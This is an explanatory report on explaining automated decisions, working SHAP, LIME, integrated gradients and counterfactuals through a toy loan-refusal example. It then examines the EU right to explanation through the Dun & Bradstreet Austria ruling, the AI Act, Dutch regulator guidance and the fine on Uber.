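# Explaining Automated Decisions for Accountability and Forensic Investigation

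## How a single automated decision can be explained

An automated decision is a decision about a person or an event that a computer system makes or largely determines. Organisations use such systems for loan and job applications, university admissions, bail and sentencing. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the numbers (weights) in a mathematical function (the model) until its outputs fit a large set of past cases, and nobody writes the rules by hand. Even a small model can be hard to read. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a model with 941 weights that was trained to predict law students' first-year grades from only three facts about each student. Research on how to explain the outputs of such models is called explainable AI.

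Someone investigating an automated decision, whether a regulator, a lawyer or the person it concerns, needs records to establish which inputs the system received and what output it produced. Explanation techniques address which of those inputs drove the output and what would have changed it. To establish who is accountable for the decision, the investigator needs the law and some knowledge of how the organisation works.

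The decision subject is the person the decision is about, and the explanation provider is the party that produces the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that the provider is typically the organisation that created the system. This does no harm when engineers debug their own model, since everybody involved wants the most revealing explanation available. But when a bank has turned down a customer who suspects discrimination, the bank is better off with an explanation that the customer cannot use against it.

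Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for a decision and can face consequences for it. Openness alone is not enough, because a lender could publish its whole model and still face no consequences for wrongly refusing a loan. Contestation is a challenge by the person the decision is about that can change the decision. Wachter and her co-authors list three things an explanation might help that person do: understand the decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. Whether the law entitles anyone to such an explanation is a separate question.

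An organisation can make a decision explicable in two broad ways. It can use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read its reasoning directly, such as a short table of points. Or it can use any model and apply a separate method after the decision to produce a post-hoc explanation. Much of the appeal of post-hoc methods is that they work with models of any complexity and do not require the organisation to disclose the model. However, post-hoc explanations may lack faithfulness, meaning they may not closely match what the model actually computed.

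### One refused loan

An invented case with three inputs shows how the main methods work. A bank's system scores every loan applicant and approves anyone who reaches 60. It refuses one applicant, who scores 35 and has a low income (A), high debt (B) and a short address history (C).

To find what produced the score of 35, an analyst needs a reference, also called a baseline, which is the input or population against which a method measures each input's contribution to the result. Here the reference is an applicant with a good income, little debt and a long address history, who scores 70. The analyst gives this applicant the refused applicant's characteristics, one at a time and in combination, and runs the system each time.

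| Characteristics taken from the refused applicant | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 70 | Approved |
| A: low income | 60 | Approved |
| B: high debt | 65 | Approved |
| C: short address history | 70 | Approved |
| A and B | 40 | Refused |
| A and C | 60 | Approved |
| B and C | 60 | Approved |
| A, B and C (the refused applicant) | 35 | Refused |

The explanation has to account for 35 lost points. Low income alone lowers the score by 10 points and high debt alone lowers it by 5, but together they lower it by 30, so 15 of those points come from the combination. Short address history lowers the score by 5 points, but only when debt is also high.

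A feature attribution method gives each input a number for its share in one output. These shares would be clear if each input had a fixed effect regardless of the others. But inputs can affect the output jointly, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they divide that joint effect among the inputs.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule for sharing in the early 1950s, as part of cooperative game theory, to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the explanation method SHAP on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replacing the players with the model's inputs and the proceeds with its output.

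The idea is to add the refused applicant's characteristics to the reference applicant one at a time and note how far the score moves at each step. The order matters. If income goes in first, it takes the score from 70 to 60 and costs 10 points. If debt is already in, income takes the score from 65 to 40 and costs 25. Since no order has a better claim than another, the method averages over all of them. For an input i the formula is:

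φ_i = Σ_S |S|!(n−|S|−1)!/n! · [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The square bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. With three inputs, it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set with one member, and 1/3 when S contains the other two inputs.

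Putting in the scores from the table gives:

φ_A = 1/3 (60−70) + 1/6 (40−65) + 1/6 (60−70) + 1/3 (35−60) = −17.5

φ_B = 1/3 (65−70) + 1/6 (40−60) + 1/6 (60−70) + 1/3 (35−60) = −15

φ_C = 1/3 (70−70) + 1/6 (60−60) + 1/6 (60−65) + 1/3 (35−40) = −2.5

The three numbers add up to −35, the difference between the reference score and the refused applicant's score. They can also be worked out without the formula. Income gets its own 10 points plus half of the 15 it shares with debt. Debt gets its own 5, half of that 15, and half of the 5 it shares with address history. Address history gets the remaining 2.5.

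The case for this rule rests on a uniqueness theorem, by which only the Shapley values satisfy four properties that an attribution should have. The shares should add up to the output (local accuracy). An absent input should get nothing (missingness). If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share should not fall (consistency). Two inputs that contribute equally in every combination should receive equal shares (symmetry), which is the reason for splitting the 15 points equally in the example. Lundberg and Lee stated that the first three properties were enough and dismissed symmetry as redundant, but van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gave a counterexample showing that the theorem needs it.

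Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as inputs are added, because three inputs make eight combinations and twenty make more than a million. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It also usually replaces the single reference applicant with a population, so the starting point becomes the model's average output for that population.

### The choice of reference

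The uniqueness theorem takes v(S) as given, and v(S) depends on the reference. Suppose the analyst compares the refused applicant with somebody who also has a low income but has little debt and a long address history. That person scores 60 in the table and gets the loan, so the difference to explain is now only 25 points.

Both people have the same income, so replacing one income with the other changes nothing and income's share is 0. Replacing debt lowers the score by 20 points if done before replacing address history (60 to 40) and by 25 if done after (60 to 35), so debt's share is the average, −22.5. Replacing address history changes nothing if done before debt and lowers the score by 5 points if done after, so its share is −2.5. Income was previously the largest factor and now has no share, although the model, the applicant and the method are the same.

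Both sets of numbers are arithmetically correct, but one explains why this applicant did worse than a well-off applicant, and the other explains why this applicant did worse than another person on a low income. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) frame the choice of reference as the question "Compared to what?" and want every study that reports attributions to state its reference. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) also recommends choosing the reference population to fit the contrast that the reader cares about. That is sound advice, though it assumes that the provider and the reader care about the same contrast. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference that a provider could use instead, and that moving from zero to the mean or the median can shift the whole attribution.

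If a bank facing a discrimination complaint explains why it refused a woman's application using a reference population made up only of women, sex will receive a share of exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it. In a similar toy example by Bordt and colleagues, with two population groups and two inputs, changing the reference data from one group to the whole dataset moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other. Results can vary even when a provider is not trying to hide anything, because the software often draws its reference people at random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs with different draws can give different explanations for the same model and the same person.

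When the method leaves an input out, it has to fill the gap with a value from the reference population. It can take that value from anyone in the population, which produces some unrealistic combinations, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage. Or it can take values only from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already in place. This avoids the unrealistic combinations but can assign part of the decision to an input the model never uses. Suppose the model never uses the postcode, and people on low incomes cluster in a few postcodes. Knowing the postcode then changes the expected income, and with it the expected score, so the postcode receives a share in the decision. The two approaches give the same result in general only when the inputs are statistically independent, and a person's income, debts and address seldom are.

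Some critics think the standard way of filling the gaps is wrong. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a model with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. When the first input is 1, the output is always 1. When the first input is 0, the output in one version of the example is −0.5 if the second input is 0 and 1.5 if it is 1. So when both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output. Yet SHAP, measured against the average over all four combinations, gives the first input 0 and the second 0.25. The arithmetic is right, and a defender could reply that SHAP accounts for the distance from an average and was never meant to identify which inputs guarantee a result. But a reader who sees a zero beside an input will probably conclude that it did not matter, which would be false here. The paper proposes keeping Shapley's formula and replacing v.

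### LIME

LIME takes a different route to the same kind of answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the observation that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. Their method makes many altered copies of the case, runs each through the model, and gives more weight to the copies that stay closer to the original. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, and the coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

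Σ_z π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the system's model, z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and his co-authors let the weight fall off exponentially with the square of the distance, at a rate that the user sets.

In the loan case, the narrowest possible neighbourhood contains the refused applicant, who scores 35, and the three cases one change away. The applicant would score 60 with a good income (leaving only B and C), 60 with little debt, and 40 with a long address history. A linear model with three coefficients and a constant fits these four points exactly, so how the points are weighted makes no difference. The model assigns −5 to address history and −25 to both income and debt, so income no longer outranks debt.

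The choice of neighbourhood affects a LIME explanation much as the choice of reference affects a SHAP explanation. If the analyst widens the neighbourhood until all eight combinations count equally, the best linear fit gives −17.5, −15 and −2.5. These equal the original Shapley values because no part of the score in this example depends on all three inputs at once. But the two methods generally give different results, since LIME's usual weights are set by convention. Lundberg and Lee derived the weighting that makes a fit of this kind always return the Shapley values, and some SHAP software uses it.

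| Method and comparison | Income | Debt | Address history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference applicant scoring 70 | −17.5 | −15 | −2.5 |
| Shapley values, low-income reference applicant scoring 60 | 0 | −22.5 | −2.5 |
| LIME, refused applicant and the cases one change away | −25 | −25 | −5 |
| LIME, all eight combinations weighted equally | −17.5 | −15 | −2.5 |

The analyst has all eight scores, which fully describe how a system with three yes-or-no inputs behaves, so the spread in this table doesn't come from missing information about the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that, in general, there is no mathematically unique way to divide credit among the inputs of a complicated function. Researchers have since measured how much the methods differ on real models.

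Whether an explanation is faithful to the model is a separate question, and LIME makes it easy to check. The narrow fit reproduces its four cases perfectly, but it predicts a score of 90 for the reference applicant, whose real score is 70. The wide fit is supposed to explain why the refused applicant was turned down, but it predicts a score of 40 for that applicant, which is 5 points too high. Ribeiro and his co-authors promised faithfulness only near the case being explained. They warn that if the model curves sharply even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest reporting an estimate of how well the explanation fits the model alongside the result. An investigator who receives a LIME explanation should ask for that estimate.

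Used in good faith, a method like LIME can reveal faults that don't show up in an accuracy figure. "'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" applies LIME to a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right 94% of the time on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A pattern like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no valid connection with it, is called a shortcut.

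### Images and gradients

An image has too many inputs to list their shares in a table, so attribution methods usually show them as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image in which the brightest pixels have the largest shares. LIME can produce one by greying out patches of similar pixels and fitting its linear model to the patches. Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes by a tiny amount.

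The plain gradient has a flaw that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a single input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and the input gets no credit, although it is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference image x′ to the actual image x:

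IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual image. The path between them includes the stretch where the output was still rising, so the method credits the input for that rise. As with Shapley values, the shares add up to the difference between the two outputs. The method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas averaging over every order of thousands of pixels would be infeasible.

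The choice of reference matters here as well. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image because the model's output for it is close to zero. But the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, which is zero for a black pixel. A black region therefore gets no share of the attribution, even if the model depends on its being black.

Requirements that seem sensible can still allow more than one explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with reference values of 0 and 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the entire output to the first input, because that input is smaller all along the path from the reference values to the actual ones, and raising the other would change nothing. The Shapley rule attributes half the output to each input, because the output stays at zero until both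 have changed. They call the choice "somewhat subjective".

### Counterfactual explanations

Most refused applicants would not know what to do with −17.5. Instead of shares, a counterfactual explanation gives changes to the input that would have changed the decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, who proposed the idea for automated decisions, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 did not get a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. By their definition, everything else stays the same. Ideally the changes are as small as possible, so that the explanation describes the nearest input with a different outcome.

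Finding that input is a search problem. Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, x′ is the altered one, and y′ is the target result. The left-hand term penalises any gap between the altered applicant's result and y′, and d(x, x′) penalises distance from the real applicant. The computer gradually raises λ until the altered applicant's result is close enough to y′.

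The explanation depends on how nearness is measured. With an ordinary squared distance, the search gave absurd results for the model of law students' grades. To reach an average predicted grade, one student would have needed a previous grade-point average of −1.6 and another of 8.4. For some students the search also changed race, which the data records as 0 or 1, to a fraction or a negative number. Wachter and colleagues made the results readable by restricting race to its two real values and dividing each change by how much that input typically varies among people. One student would then have had an average prediction with an entrance exam score of 34, while another would have needed to score 33.5 and be white.

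In the loan case, two explanations are equally short. Changing only the refused applicant's income to match the reference applicant's gives a score of 60, which is enough for the loan. Changing only the debt to match also gives 60. A longer address history alone gives 40, which is not enough. The provider can therefore tell the applicant either that income was too low or that debt was too high. Both statements are true, and an applicant who hears only one has no reason to suspect the other. Real systems offer many more explanations to choose from. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual.

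*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines what a provider could do with the freedom to choose which explanation to give. It defines cherry-picking as reporting an explanation that does not rank first in the provider's own ranking. In one invented case, a lender tells a woman it refused that she would have succeeded with a higher income and two more years of work. She would also have succeeded if she were a man, with nothing else changed. The lender says it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, but breaks that rule to withhold this one.

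The definition is clear, but an outsider can rarely apply it, since the provider can also choose how to rank the candidate explanations after seeing them. In another example from Hinns and colleagues, the explanation with the fewest changes alters income and sex. If the lender ranks by overall distance instead, the top explanation leaves sex unchanged and requires a permanent job, slightly more income and one more year of age. Both criteria are standard. Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure often could not distinguish picked explanations from honest ones, because valid explanations often varied more among themselves than they differed because of the picking. They recommend fixing the procedure in advance and making it reproducible, which seems right because later inspection can achieve so little.

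Applicants who act on a counterfactual may assume more than it guarantees. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank telling a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she needs $14,000 to be approved. She plans to save for two years, assuming that having more than $14,000 would be at least as good and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. A counterfactual guarantees neither, because it describes a single point, and a complicated model may refuse applicants just beyond it. They propose adding a card that states the limits within which the advice holds. One of their examples, computed from a real credit dataset, advises an applicant to build up savings and adds that the advice no longer applies if the applicant opens a checking account.

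The worry behind the cards has a mathematical basis. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, an earlier paper by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. It proves that a counterfactual alone is not informative when the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP values are not informative when it could be any decision tree. These results concern models of unlimited complexity, so explanations of simpler models may still be informative. But the recipient cannot tell from the explanation alone which kind of model produced it.

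### Rerunning the system

A rerun test resembles a counterfactual explanation but serves a different purpose. An investigator changes one input, runs the actual system again and compares the outputs. In the loan case, the investigator might resubmit the refused application with only the debt corrected and find that the score rises from 35 to 60.

A counterfactual search and a rerun test differ mainly in who chooses which changes to examine. A counterfactual search looks for changes that would produce a given outcome, and the provider decides which of them to report. In a rerun test, the investigator decides what to change, and a result of "no difference" is as useful as any other. This is valuable when discrimination is suspected, because the investigator can change only the applicant's sex, whereas a provider's counterfactual might never mention sex. Wachter and colleagues state explicitly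 that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the provider's explanations altogether and test the decisions directly. This probably goes a little too far. When a system has hundreds of inputs, the examiner can use an attribution to decide quickly which ones to test first, though the evidence still has to come from rerunning the system with those inputs changed.

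A rerun test requires the version of the system that made the decision and the inputs it received at the time, and an organisation may have kept neither. Changing one input at a time can also miss causes that are each enough to produce the outcome. If the bank's threshold were 65, correcting only the income or only the debt would give a score of 60, which is still a refusal. An investigator who could see only approvals and refusals might report that neither input mattered, although correcting both would raise the score to 70. Testing combinations or obtaining the scores avoids this mistake. Changing a single input can also produce a profile of a person who could not exist, and the investigator may learn little from the system's response about how it treats real people.

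### What inputs and outputs cannot settle

None of these methods checks whether the inputs are accurate. If the debt on the refused applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name, SHAP will still assign it −15, and the bank can still truthfully report that the applicant would have got the loan with less debt. The explanation would be faithful to the model, but the decision would still be wrong. An explanation can help the applicant see which entry to check, which Wachter and colleagues count among its uses, but checking the entry requires a bank statement or a credit file.

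A counterfactual explanation also cannot establish whether the rule is lawful. The counterfactuals for law students show that the predicted grade depended on race, which is strong evidence of a problem. But Wachter and colleagues caution that the influence of a protected characteristic does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because the law may accept a justification for using it. One person's explanation also cannot show how a system treats a group, and Wachter and colleagues expect statistics on large numbers of decisions to be more useful for detecting systematic bias.

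Causes in the world are a third matter, probably the one readers most often get wrong. An attribution of −15 to debt describes how the score responds to the number in that field. It does not show that debt makes people default, or that paying it off would leave the applicant's income and savings unchanged. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data came about, which studies rarely state and the data seldom satisfy. Sometimes the real cause is not among the inputs. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model that receives a patient's age and blood pressure but not whether the patient smokes. An explanation of its output could present age as the cause of a disease that came from smoking.

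## A refused phone contract in Austria and the right to an explanation

In the European Union, a person who faces an automated decision can demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that explanation must contain, and its reading of EU law binds national courts. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began with a refused phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

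A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK because an automated credit assessment rated her not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her.

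D&B had given CK little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". The information also showed that she had very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B in October 2019, and the ruling became final. D&B then supplied nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, this time in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to help it determine exactly what information D&B had to give her.

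The expert concluded that D&B had to disclose at least:

- the personal data about CK that went into the factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B gave CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for example, the age bands)

With these four items CK could calculate her own score, but this would show only that D&B's figures were consistent with one another. Suppose D&B said that three factors counted equally and that CK's values were 80, 90 and 70. She could confirm that the average is 80, but not that anyone had used it to judge her. The expert therefore added a fifth item, a list of scores that D&B had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. If the list included someone with the same three values and a score of 30, CK would know that the stated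 rule was false.

The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B's information was untrue, since it described CK as a good credit risk even though the operator had refused CK as a bad one. In 2022 the court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled CK to check the information's accuracy. It reasoned that the right to an explanation would otherwise be useless, because any company could give a false one.

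### The GDPR's two articles and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

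Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences. Neither article uses the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. This left room to doubt whether a right to an explanation existed.

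It was also unclear whether the credit agency or the lender makes the decision. The agency could say that it only produces scores and that the lender decides, while the lender could say that it does not know how the agency calculates them. The CJEU dealt with this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Bytesize Legal Update's *Automated decision making back in the spotlight*, the court ruled that an agency itself makes an automated decision when it generates a score by automated means and supplies it to lenders who rely heavily on it. The person can therefore go to the agency, which knows how it calculated the score. CK's dispute is similar, since D&B produced the score and the phone operator refused the contract, and the CJEU put her case on hold until it had decided SCHUFA. The Vienna court then maintained its questions, because SCHUFA had settled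 who owes an explanation but not what the explanation must contain.

### What the Court required

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The company must provide this explanation even if the system is complicated.

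The judges derived this standard mainly from the purpose of the right. People need the information to give their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22, and they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. A company therefore cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process. The judges considered neither of these concise or intelligible enough for the person to use, even if complete and accurate.

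For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person the extent to which different data "would have led to a different result". This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it also lets the company choose which changes to report. Such an explanation could help CK challenge the refusal, even though she could hardly change her date of birth or sex to get a phone contract. If D&B had to tell her that the operator would have accepted a man with otherwise identical data, she would have strong grounds for a complaint.

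PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a loan applicant in Finland who received an explanation of this kind. A system had automatically rejected his application, and when he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The disclosure set off a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms. The explanation was effective because it covered characteristics that the lender might have preferred not to mention.

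The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Vienna court therefore still had to decide what D&B must hand over. The ruling gives that court a purpose to work towards and a few limits, but no list like the expert's. *Going beyond computer says no* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, argues that the Court left open what counts as meaningful information. The article looks to computer science and US standards agencies for more concrete criteria.

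### Can CK check the answer?

The CJEU separated questions about accuracy that the Vienna court had combined. CK's right to check whether her personal data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give her access to the data, not from the right to an explanation. If D&B withheld the profile it actually sent to the operator, she can demand that profile too. If that profile differed from the one D&B showed her, the company must explain the difference, including the procedure and principles that led to the actual result.

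That last point addresses CK's immediate complaint, since D&B cannot satisfy the law by explaining a favourable score that nobody used. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores or recognise a general right to enough information to verify an explanation. CK had reason to doubt D&B's account because it contradicted the refusal, a clue that would be missing for someone given a false explanation that fits the outcome.

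Ljubiša Metikoš, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks this is a serious defect. In *A Procedural Sedative* (2025), he argues that EU law provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. Like Bordt and colleagues, he worries that companies choose explanations that serve their own interests, in this case by calming the person down. Without technical information, outsiders may find it almost impossible to assess the system or the company's account of it. He also doubts that explanations of complex models are reliable, and researchers have tested directly whether they are.

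The criticism goes slightly too far on the law. A company that describes a procedure it did not use has not explained the one "actually applied", so a false explanation breaches the GDPR as the Court reads it. But CK has no way to prove the breach. Metikoš also reads the judgment as excluding technical information such as the formula. The Court held only that a formula alone is not enough and that a company need not necessarily disclose its full algorithm. This seems to leave a national court free to order D&B to provide both a readable explanation and the formula behind it, although companies that want to keep their formulas secret will cite the same paragraphs of the judgment.

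Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret or contains other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

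This matters for the comparison scores because they belong to other people. The Vienna court had asked whether a judge or regulator could examine such data privately and use them to test the company's explanation. The CJEU required the company to give the data to the authority or court, which must balance the competing rights and interests, but did not expressly require anyone to run that test. A regulator could run it, since the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs for its work. It could compare CK's score with others or order a rerun test.

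Metikoš points out that regulators are already overloaded and expects companies to use the procedure to delay. CK's case supports that worry. She won a final judgment in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what it required. In an earlier comment, *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš (2025) called the ruling a pyrrhic victory for contestation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

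The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a right to an explanation that applies even when a human is involved in the decision. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, including most of the systems used to assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

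A company therefore cannot avoid Article 86 by having an employee approve each result. In other respects the article is narrower than the GDPR. It covers only AI systems, so a simple scoring formula with hand-chosen weights may fall outside it. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Its wording is no more precise than the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved".

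When Metikoš wrote in August 2025, the CJEU had not yet interpreted Article 86. He hopes judges will use it to require interpretable models and to open systems to outside critics, but concedes that this would take a radically different view of what the law requires. As worded, Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role, which a company could give without switching to a different model.

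### What a regulator expects from an explanation

National regulators have to turn the Court's standard into instructions that a bank or insurer can follow. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published 31 pages of draft guidance in April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. In its notice for a workshop on the draft, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the AP promised to publish the final version later that year.

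The AP distinguishes between a general explanation of the process, which an organisation should offer everyone before it decides, and a specific explanation of one decision, which it must give on request. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what the specific explanation should contain: the personal data used as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm, and how the data relate to the decision. The essential elements include the weight of each factor in the decision and any intermediate scores or categories. The organisation normally has one month to reply, and up to two more if the request is complex.

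This is more than the CJEU spelled out, and it restores much of what the Viennese expert wanted. CK would learn the weights and intermediate steps as well as the data. She would still not get other people's scores, so she could follow D&B's account but not test it.

The AP names SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations as ways to explain more complicated models. But according to PPC Land, it also cites an interdisciplinary study which concluded that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, so organisations may have to add further information. The AP knows of no adequate technique for the most opaque models, and it wants organisations to establish whether they will be able to explain such a model's decisions before they deploy it. It also rejects a language model's account of itself as an explanation. If the final guidance keeps this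 position, some organisations will have to choose a simpler model or have a person make the decision.

The draft is strict about trade secrets. A general worry about commercial interests, or about applicants gaming the system, does not justify limiting an explanation. An organisation with a specific, genuine reason to withhold information must still explain as much as it can, say that it has left something out and why, and tell the person how to complain to the AP or go to court.

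The AP follows an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. In the AP's example of a bad explanation, a lender tells an applicant that a high score on "FEAT_1_V.0.1" led to the rejection. In its improved version, the lender says that it rejected the application and that the amount requested was the most significant factor. This is much easier to read, but the applicant still can't tell from it how much smaller the loan would have had to be, or whether the lender recorded the amount correctly. To challenge the decision, the applicant would also need the rest of the specific explanation.

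In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the AP published the same month, nearly two in five did not know they have a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator, the AP, fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority CNIL, the case began with a complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, made in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. The AP handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

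The decision covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips without intending to complete them. The AP also found that the software deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. Drivers immediately lost their income from the platform. The AP held that Uber had broken the rule against solely automated decisions and had told drivers too little about how it made such decisions.

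Uber disputes this and has appealed. In the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes the company as saying that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber maintains that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The AP based the amount on Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) that the fine is about 1.85% of turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The AP stated that Uber has since stopped the conduct.

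The definition of human involvement is likely to matter on appeal. A legal note on Mondaq reports the AP's view that a human review must be effective and able to change the outcome, and that Uber's was not. Establishing whether a review met that standard requires evidence of what Uber's staff did between the software's warning and the loss of a driver's account, such as who looked at the case, when, and with what authority. It does not require knowing how much a particular detour or rating contributed to a suspension. Even an accurate SHAP explanation of the fraud score would not contain the evidence needed.

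Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions affecting them, which eventually led to the Dutch investigation. Drivers have also gone to court. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) describes three judgments of April 2023 in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted drivers' requests for information about the algorithms of Uber and its competitor Ola.

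The fine would hold Uber accountable, but it would come six years after the complaint and would not compensate drivers for the weeks or months of work they lost. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. PPC Land notes that the proposed text would allow this even where a human could have made the decision, and that this would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct.

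### When an explanation discourages an appeal

The CJEU treats explanation as a means of contesting a decision. An experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin suggests that explanations can also make people less inclined to contest one. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, others of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none.

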